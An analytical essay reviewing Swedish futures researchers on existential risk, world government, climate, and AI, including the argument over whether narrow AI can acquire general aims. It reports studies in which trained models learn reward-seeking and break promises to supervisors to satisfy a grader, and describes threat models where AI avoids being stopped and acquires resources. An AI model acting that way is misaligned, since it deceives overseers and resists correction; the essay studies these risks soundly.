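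Constructivists think that ideas such as honour and status shape what states want. Alexander Wendt's argument starts from the desire to be recognised as an equal. Those who don't get recognition fight for it, and even the dominant side is dissatisfied, because respect from people it looks down on means little. So only mutual recognition is stable. States first come to accept each other's right to exist, then band together against those who break the peace, and finally need a world state to stop anyone from opting out. Wendt guesses that this will take about 200 years, with setbacks.

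Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to make war less likely. Trade makes war more expensive. Institutions are harder to set up than to maintain, as Robert Keohane argued, so states tend to stay in them and add more. Democracies seldom fight each other, and Francis Fukuyama expected democracy to spread everywhere. The result would look like a global version of the European Union.

### How good is the prediction?

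Jebari and Adler show that each of the three rival schools contains some people who predict the same outcome, which is weaker evidence than if all three theories implied it. But John Mearsheimer, one of the best-known living realists, thinks that states will never give up their independence to institutions, which he regards as tools of the strongest states, and that oceans prevent any one country from conquering the world.

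Jebari and Adler leave the liberals to answer the first objection. They answer the second by pointing to nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, satellites and cyberwarfare, which let a country project power much further than the British Empire could. They are probably right, but this only makes a world empire more feasible, and a war to create one is among the dangers a world system is supposed to remove.

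Deudney's contribution also mostly describes what states would have to build to be safe in a nuclear age. Their reason to build it is some evidence that they will, but they have not done so in about eighty years of living with nuclear weapons. Neither version of Burnham's forecast has come true.

On timing, Jebari and Adler note that world trade rose from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022, and list new institutions from the Helsinki Accords of 1975 to the International Criminal Court of 2002. The most recent of these institutions is more than twenty years old, and a rising trade share does not show that states are getting closer to accepting an authority above them. In *We Will Need to Be Lucky* (Buzan, 2026), the international relations scholar Barry Buzan describes, by contrast, a "deep pluralist" order in which leadership on climate change is a problem.

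Even if the prediction is correct, the hypothesis also requires the system to last. Jebari and Adler answer that each predicted form is stable according to the theory that predicts it. Wendt thinks that every other arrangement eventually breaks down over struggles for recognition, and Fukuyama thinks that no rival ideology can satisfy people as well as liberal democracy. Deudney's form is stable only as long as Earth is the sole geopolitical actor, which settlements on other planets might change.

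These theories are based on a few centuries of history, but the hypothesis relies on them for a claim about thousands of centuries. Over such a long period, even a small chance of failure matters a great deal. A world system might cut the risk of extinction to 1 in 10,000 per century but have a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any given century, after which the risk would return permanently to one in six. A civilisation under that system would last about 100 more centuries on average, compared with 10,000 if the system never collapsed. If a new system always emerged after three dangerous centuries, the average would still be only about 240.

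### Would the risk fall far enough?

Thorstad briefly considered world unity and thought it would help too little. Even if states care only about their own citizens, several already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so merging everyone into one state would make extinction at most twenty times as important to their governments. This is far less than the hypothesis requires.

Jebari and Adler can fairly reply that a world system would lower the risk mainly by removing the causes of war and arms races, even if leaders cared no more about extinction than they do now. Thorstad's factor of twenty measures how much a government has at stake, and we can infer little from that about how much safer the world would be.

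They do not say how large the reduction would be, however. Going from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 would mean eliminating 99.94 per cent of the risk. Ord's estimate for natural risks alone is 1 in 10,000, so practically every human-made risk would have to disappear. His estimate for climate change is 1 in 1,000, ten times the entire reduced risk.

If a world system removed 99 per cent of today's risk, the risk would fall to 1 in 600 per century. If the system arrived after three centuries, humanity would last about 350 centuries on average, and halving this century's risk would add about 35. That is seventy times the gain under constant risk, but far less than 580. Even 99 per cent looks optimistic, since pessimists such as Ord attribute much of the danger to engineered pandemics and AI. A small group might be able to cause a pandemic without help from a great power, and peace between states would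 not prevent that.

Jebari and Adler draw a modest conclusion that fits these figures. They say their argument may not support a future of a billion years, but it does make the coming centuries, and perhaps millennia, look more survivable. This is reasonable, and considerably weaker than the time of perils hypothesis as they state it.

### Could a world government be the catastrophe?

Jebari and Adler answer four objections about whether a world system would reduce risk enough, last, arrive in time and be possible at all. They don't discuss tyranny, and strictly they don't have to, because their subject is extinction and a world dictatorship might keep the species alive for a very long time. But a dictatorship that never ended would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, so it would be an existential catastrophe.

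The stability the argument depends on makes this worse. Dictatorships today can lose wars, fall behind their neighbours or lose citizens to emigration, but a world dictatorship would have no neighbours. Wendt could reply that a regime that denies people recognition will eventually provoke revolt, and Deudney's division of authority is meant to stop anyone from taking full control. These replies apply only to particular kinds of world system. Jebari and Adler treat a loose union and a centralised world state as much the same for their purposes, which is defensible when assessing extinction risk but a mistake when assessing existential risk.

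A small chance of permanent tyranny might still be worth accepting if the fall in extinction risk were real and lasting. A one-off 10 per cent chance, for example, would be lower than Ord's figure for this century alone. But nobody can reliably estimate either the chance of tyranny or the fall in extinction risk.

### Preparing for what nobody has foreseen

Jebari's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2015) deals with "black swan" extinction events, which are threats that nobody has thought of before they happen. A standard risk analysis lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, so it can't include a threat that is missing from the list. Jebari turns instead to engineering safety, and does not rely on political forecasts. Engineers make a bridge stronger than any expected load requires, and put several independent barriers around a dangerous process, without knowing exactly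 what might go wrong.

His main application is continuously occupied, isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges. A refuge lowers the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone, whatever its cause, while a world system mostly lowers the chance that the catastrophe happens. The two could work together, and a single country could build a refuge without waiting 200 years for a world state. Refuges are less useful against an intelligent enemy that would look for them, or against a slow change that makes the surface uninhabitable for longer than the supplies last.

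Arrhenius made a related argument about climate change at the Rausing Symposium in Lund in 2026. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *The climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes*, his main message was that the most likely outcome is a very poor basis for decisions. People insure their houses, for example, even though a fire is unlikely. He wants an open debate about which climate risks people are willing to take and which they cannot accept.

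He is surely right that policy should consider improbable disasters. The insurance comparison is less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn, and nobody has comparable records for extreme warming. Insurance also pays to rebuild a house after a fire, but a climate catastrophe has to be prevented.

Arrhenius also rejected the idea that researchers should play down serious risks to avoid paralysing the public. He cited an institute study of around 9,000 people in 14 countries, in which only 3 per cent of the most worried had low support for climate measures, compared with 41 per cent of the least worried. This counts against the claim that very worried people give up. It doesn't show that frightening people would increase support, since the same political views may lead people both to worry more and to favour climate policy.

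### *Människans skymning*

Jebari's book *Människans skymning* ("The twilight of humankind"), which the Swedish publisher Verbal published in 2026, covers many of the same dangers for general readers. Mats Wingborg reviewed it favourably in Dagens Arena's *Långa perspektiv för att rädda mänskligheten*. He reports that Jebari defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than ten million people on at least two continents. Much of the book concerns "polycrises", in which several crises make each other worse. For example, a climate crisis could lead to economic stagnation, new flows of refugees and greater tension between states.

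Jebari's proposals include drastic cuts in emissions, bans on cryptocurrencies and tax havens (which he thinks help terrorists and authoritarian states), and stronger global governance to prevent armed attacks. He also thinks it is not unreasonable that several decades of negative growth could help control the climate crisis. Wingborg's one clear complaint is that he wanted more about the risk of losing control of AI.

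The working paper treats global governance as a probable result of history, while the book treats it as something people should fight for. Both can be true, but the more likely global governance is to come anyway, the less fighting for it matters, except to how soon it comes and what kind it is.

In Flamman's *En hoppfull guide till världens undergång*, Jebari told interviewer Paulina Sokolow that he began writing the book during the pandemic, that some of the darkness of that time remains in it, and that he is still an optimist. He called sustainability an illusion, because humans have always left some destruction behind. According to Wingborg, the book instead defends a "dynamic" sustainability, in which a society is sustainable if later generations can meet their needs with the resources they have at the time. Jebari compared humanity to a shark, which suffocates if it stops moving but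 must also save its energy.

He added that new problems will inevitably follow once we have solved the present ones. This is in tension with the idea that extinction risk will fall permanently. Both could be true if no later problem is deadly enough to end the species, but a defender of the time of perils hypothesis has to show this.

Dagens Arena and Flamman are both left-wing Swedish publications, and Jebari told Flamman that he wants to abolish capitalism, though not because that would solve the climate crisis. Neither article closely examines his claims about probability, so they are better evidence of the book's appeal than of whether its arguments are sound.

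### How much could a surviving civilisation achieve?

The calculations so far count every century as equally valuable. Thorstad also considers futures in which later centuries are worth more, because more people are alive or their lives are better. With the risk fixed at one in six, halving it this century is worth 3 times the value of the present century if value grows in proportion to time, and 33 times if it grows with the square of time. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, the figure is about 540, almost as high as in the three-century time of perils. So prevention can be enormously valuable even if the risk doesn't fall. But most of that value lies more than 1,000 years away, and Thorstad doubts that such an expansion would start soon enough or continue for long enough.

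Anders Sandberg studies how far growth of this kind could go. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023), he described exploratory engineering, the method behind his book project *Grand Futures*. It means working out designs for things that nobody can yet build, using well-understood physics and generous safety margins, and ignoring the budget. The British Interplanetary Society did this in the late 1930s, when it designed a rocket to take people to the moon and back. The rocket looked very different from the Apollo craft, but the design gave people reason to think the trip was possible. Sandberg uses the same method to ask whether galaxies could be moved. Designs like these can show what physics allows, but not what anyone will choose to do or whether humanity will live long enough to try. In *What is the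 Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), Sandberg and David Manheim argued that, unless current physics is badly wrong, the value our decisions can create is finite, because light speed limits how much of the universe we can reach and a finite region can hold only so much information. Cubic growth must therefore stop eventually. The limit is so high that it hardly affects a comparison between 5 centuries and 5,800, but it blocks the argument that preventing extinction must outweigh everything else because the future could be infinitely valuable.

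## What do the institute's researchers argue about advanced AI?

A computer program can beat every human at one task and have no aims beyond it. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) use this fact in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* to argue against the well-known fear that a narrow AI system might improve itself until it suddenly became a general agent, a system whose aims can direct its behaviour in many different settings. Their main example of a narrow system is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

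### Why AlphaZero stays at the chessboard

Jebari and Lundborg's argument starts from the idea, usually traced to David Hume, that beliefs alone never make anyone act. More accurate beliefs can help people reach their goals but don't give them goals. Jebari and Lundborg define an agent as desiring something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about, which requires no feelings or consciousness. They attribute beliefs and desires to a machine whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, so they count even a thermostat as an agent, though a very specialised one.

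They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it creates a new desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero only desires to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

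The argument then has four steps:

1. A system can acquire new beliefs by itself, because the world can confirm or correct them. Someone who believes it is raining can look out of the window.
2. The world can't correct a desire in this way. A new desire must come from one the system already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A desire can't produce another desire that is more productive than itself. AlphaZero can go from wanting a winning position to wanting to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but never to wanting paper clips.
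4. A general agent needs productive desires, so a narrow system can't turn itself into one, however good it becomes at its task.

The third step is close to true by definition, because if AlphaZero's aim could lead it to seek more computers, that aim would count as productive. Jebari and Lundborg accept that a machine built to maximise the number of paper clips has a productive aim. The aim sounds narrow, but it could lead the machine to learn chess or to get rid of people who might interfere. So the argument depends on whether real machines have aims like AlphaZero's or like the paper-clip machine's.

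Jebari and Lundborg think we tend to attribute desires to machines that don't have them. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a program steers a character that must save sheep and avoid a wolf. He thinks the program acquires a desire to survive, since a dead character saves no sheep. They reply that the program has only learned which sequence of moves scores best in that maze, and would not avoid a different predator. A robot vacuum cleaner follows simple rules, such as turning at a random angle when it bumps into something, and isn't trying to clean the room either.

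Jebari and Lundborg concede that people could build a general agent on purpose. They also describe "accidental emergence", in which researchers build a general agent while believing it to be a narrow one. In their example, a machine called Iron Ore AI aims to produce pig iron and at first is not intelligent enough to look dangerous. As it learns more, it discovers that there is ore under human settlements and starts planning to remove the settlements. Jebari and Lundborg consider such a mistake unlikely but do not try to show that it is. They conclude that limiting the creation of general agents is a realistic goal, and that governments should monitor and guide AI development.

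### Training can supply the missing desires

*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the most damaging objection. A system that learns to play the computer game StarCraft has no aims when training begins. The training algorithm then adjusts it repeatedly until it tries to win. The system didn't derive this aim from an earlier one, and no programmer wrote it in directly.

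If the training algorithm is part of the system, then a system without general aims can acquire them by itself, and the argument fails. If the algorithm is an outside influence, the argument holds but no longer rules out much. Jebari and Lundborg would probably take the second view, because they treat natural selection as a kind of external programmer of animals. But the passage they criticise, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, is about purposeful behaviour that emerges from "powerful search processes". A training algorithm is such a process, so Bostrom's worry stands whether or not the algorithm is part of the system.

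A reader commenting on the reply added that language models learn to predict text written by humans, who are general agents, and may therefore learn to act like general agents. AlphaZero learned without human examples.

The difference matters more than it did in 2020 because companies now deliberately build general-purpose agents. They usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers choose the tasks and the grader, but they don't directly choose what the model comes to aim at.

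Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how training can spread a trait that the grader never rewards. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the model's answers, one round of training changes its average level *T* by

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. Suppose 20 per cent of answers show the trait, and training makes those answers 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the trait rises to 30 per cent. It doesn't matter why those answers scored well.

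In their experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The grader rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow them as an easy way to score well, and in a later test it followed almost every wrong suggestion.

A habit of this kind is still narrow. Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, is more relevant to Jebari and Lundborg's argument. It is a very productive desire in their sense, because it can direct behaviour wherever a grader might be present. *Physics of RL*, a post that analyses a simple mathematical model of training, suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when the training tasks are more diverse. With enough diversity, it can become dominant even if it is very rare at first. The result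 assumes that thinking about the grader improves scores on average, and that this skill carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If that is right, training on a set of narrow tasks can produce a broad aim that no single task requires.

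Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also provide some direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at different points in one training run. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

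| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was influenced much more by what the grader wanted, and the choice was often explicit in its written reasoning. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 coding tests, though more strongly in some than in others.

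These versions of o3 were not the one OpenAI released, and the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the effect may depend on details of how OpenAI trains its models. Reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

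The developers know that their systems are general, so none of this is quite the accidental emergence that Jebari and Lundborg describe. But the developers may be wrong about what the systems are aiming at. The 2020 paper doesn't cover this combination of intended generality and unintended aims, though it is now the main worry.

Part of the argument still holds. Becoming better at a task doesn't by itself give a system wider aims, and AlphaZero would not start making paper clips after another billion games of chess. Anyone who needs a system for one well-defined job can still train a narrow one and keep most of the safety that Jebari and Lundborg had in mind. If generality has to come from somewhere, as they claim, regulators can look for its source in the tasks, graders and data that developers use.

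But the argument gives little reassurance about AI as a whole. It was good news in 2020 because a general agent would probably exist only if someone tried to build one, and several large companies have since started trying.

### Sandberg on the race to build better AI

*AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), Sandberg's essay for the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences dated 16 November 2026, is about what happens when AI builds better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. For decades few people took it seriously, since AI could barely write simple programs. AI can now carry out whole software projects, including testing.

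Sandberg cites Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research projects led by AI rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. He warns against reading too much into such numbers, because it is easy to write a lot of unnecessary code. He is more impressed by how easily the method scales, since a company can start another AI researcher in the cloud quickly and cheaply, without searching for candidates.

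This is consistent with the argument about AlphaZero, because the AI systems that now do research are already general. But it makes the claim that new aims must come from outside less reassuring. If one AI system designs the tasks and graders that train the next, the outside influence is another machine, and people have to understand both to know what kind of system they are getting.

His account of the danger goes back to discussions among futurists in the 1990s and later at the Future of Humanity Institute. An AI system could have almost any goal, and most goals are easier to achieve if the system acquires resources, avoids being stopped and stays in existence. Most goals are also very harmful to humanity if a powerful system pursues them far enough. Self-improvement makes this worse by shortening the time between when people can easily outwit AI and when they can't.

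It could also lead to a winner-takes-all outcome. Companies or states that believe they must win to keep control of their own future then have a strong reason to hurry, even if doing so is less safe. Sandberg considers this one of the more likely routes to a global disaster.

He adds that people don't have to believe superintelligence is imminent to worry about AI. AI already helps people with harmful aims, and his examples include Boko Haram, hackers and authoritarian states. He also points out that AI-designed viruses have been shown to work. The viruses in the study he cites infect bacteria, not people, so the study is only indirect evidence about pandemic risk.

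Sandberg advises Swedish decision-makers to take the warnings from AI companies seriously and to plan for a radically different world. He thinks the companies' leaders largely mean what they say, although people in politics and finance usually assume that a business leader who warns of danger has a hidden motive. He writes that the US and Chinese governments are starting to realise that the warnings are largely sincere, but that the EU has not yet done so.

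He is right that a warning can be both sincere and useful to the person who gives it. Neither sincerity nor a commercial motive would show whether the warning is true. Sweden does not train the leading models, so much of its planning has to be about coping with other people's decisions. That could mean protecting computer systems against more capable attackers, or keeping public services running if a foreign supplier changes its terms.

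### Why he is still hopeful

Two months before the essay, Sandberg gave an interview for IT-säkerhetspodden's *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026). The host, Erik Zalitis, introduced him as someone who sees the problems of AI as solvable and the future as full of potential. Sandberg drew on the futurist Fred Polak, who held that societies use a stock of familiar images to think about the future. When people discuss the risks of AI, they tend to picture the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*, which Sandberg doesn't think describes the danger well.

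He gives more of his reasons in *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast in which the host asks him to suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2030. He first assumes that the systems are safe enough not to destroy the world. Even then, he says, AI could tear the world apart if it made people more powerful without also making them better at coordinating.

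If things go well, material goods and services would become very cheap. Everyone could have the staff that only rich people have now, including lawyers and personal coaches. Some things would remain scarce, such as the villa with the best view of Lake Como, or being the most admired person at a party. But if anyone could send an endless supply of digital lawyers after anyone else, everyone would need one of their own for protection.

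He doesn't expect all of this to happen overnight. A superintelligent system might order parts for a data centre, but the ship carrying them would go no faster, and a new kind of aircraft would still need testing and approval. There is also a limit to how much energy people can use on Earth. If humanity used a hundred times as much as today, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about one degree, even with no carbon emissions. These limits would slow the physical effects of an intelligence explosion but have much less effect on what a system can do through software or by persuading people.

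A more technical reason for hope is that error-prone processes, if they are good enough to begin with, can be combined into one that makes far fewer errors. Sandberg thinks AI may become good enough for this to work. For example, if three systems each give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. With five systems, the figure is 0.9 per cent. But if each system is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a vote among three is wrong even more often, 65 per cent of the time.

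The calculation holds only if the systems make mistakes independently. Copies of one model, or models trained in similar ways, may well make the same mistake at the same time. Reward-seeking is a particularly bad case, because every copy that seeks reward from the same grader has the same incentive to give the wrong answer. Redundancy would help more if the systems had different developers and training, and if people checked some of the results.

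Sandberg doesn't want people to hand everything over to reliable machines either. He imagines a "cyborg civilization" in which superintelligent systems guide and coordinate, but people debate ethical advice with them and build their own preferences into the system. He set aside his book on grand futures to finish another, *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, about human autonomy in an era of AI and existential risk, a subject he told an interviewer felt urgent. He has since returned to the first book.

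One of Sandberg's examples shows how hard it will be to protect autonomy. In a survey about hypothetical pills, only 9 per cent of people wanted one that would make them kinder, while pills for better memory and alertness were popular. Sandberg thinks people are afraid of losing themselves if they change something so close to who they are. But a society with very powerful technology might decide that it can't risk having cruel or unstable citizens. He expects the amount of "therapy and adjustment" a state may require of people to become a political question.

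Sandberg and Jebari mostly address different questions. Jebari and Lundborg ask where an AI system's aims could come from, while Sandberg asks what follows if powerful systems have bad aims or serve people who do. Sandberg's scenario starts with companies that build general systems on purpose, so it doesn't depend on a narrow system becoming general by itself. Jebari's later work on world governance shows that he shares Sandberg's worry about competition. They differ more on the prospects for restraint. In their 2020 paper, Jebari and Lundborg treat limits on general agents as realistic, whereas Sandberg describes a race whose leaders have strong reasons not to slow down.

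### Who decides when AI helps to govern?

AI can change who holds power long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The Institute for Futures Studies' page *How AI transforms democratic governance* describes a project on this that runs from 2026 to 2027 with funding from the Swedish Research Council. Johannes Himmelreich leads the project, and H. Orri Stefánsson is the other member. The project's central idea is "distributed discretion", meaning that administrative authority is spread across technical infrastructure, system design, legal decisions and the ways citizens can contest a result.

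A caseworker used to judge whether the medical certificate in an application for sickness benefit was convincing. If an AI system sorts the applications, part of that judgement moves to the engineers who chose its training data and to the manager who decided how many cases a human should review. Parliament may never have debated either choice, and an applicant who appeals may meet only the last official in the process.

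In his project, Himmelreich also argues that a professional civil service acts as an "epistemic check" in a democracy. Officials know things that ministers don't, and can notice when a rule produces absurd results. Automation could weaken this check by removing those officials. It could also strengthen the check, since a system that records every decision may reveal a pattern that no single caseworker could see. Himmelreich plans to test this theory against research on how public agencies use AI, which should help show when each effect is stronger. Jebari is also working on automated decisions in the public sector, as part of Eva Erman's project.

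In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Erman and the political theorist Markus Furendal criticize the tendency to judge the global governance of AI only by its results. They argue that its legitimacy also depends on how the rules are made, and requires at least a minimum of democracy. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance falls short, and that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI systems would make it even less legitimate.

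Their argument complicates efforts to slow the race that Sandberg describes. A few governments and companies could probably agree on limits much faster than they could if everyone affected had a say. Such an agreement might prevent a disaster but still lack legitimacy, and the people it excluded would have less reason to comply.
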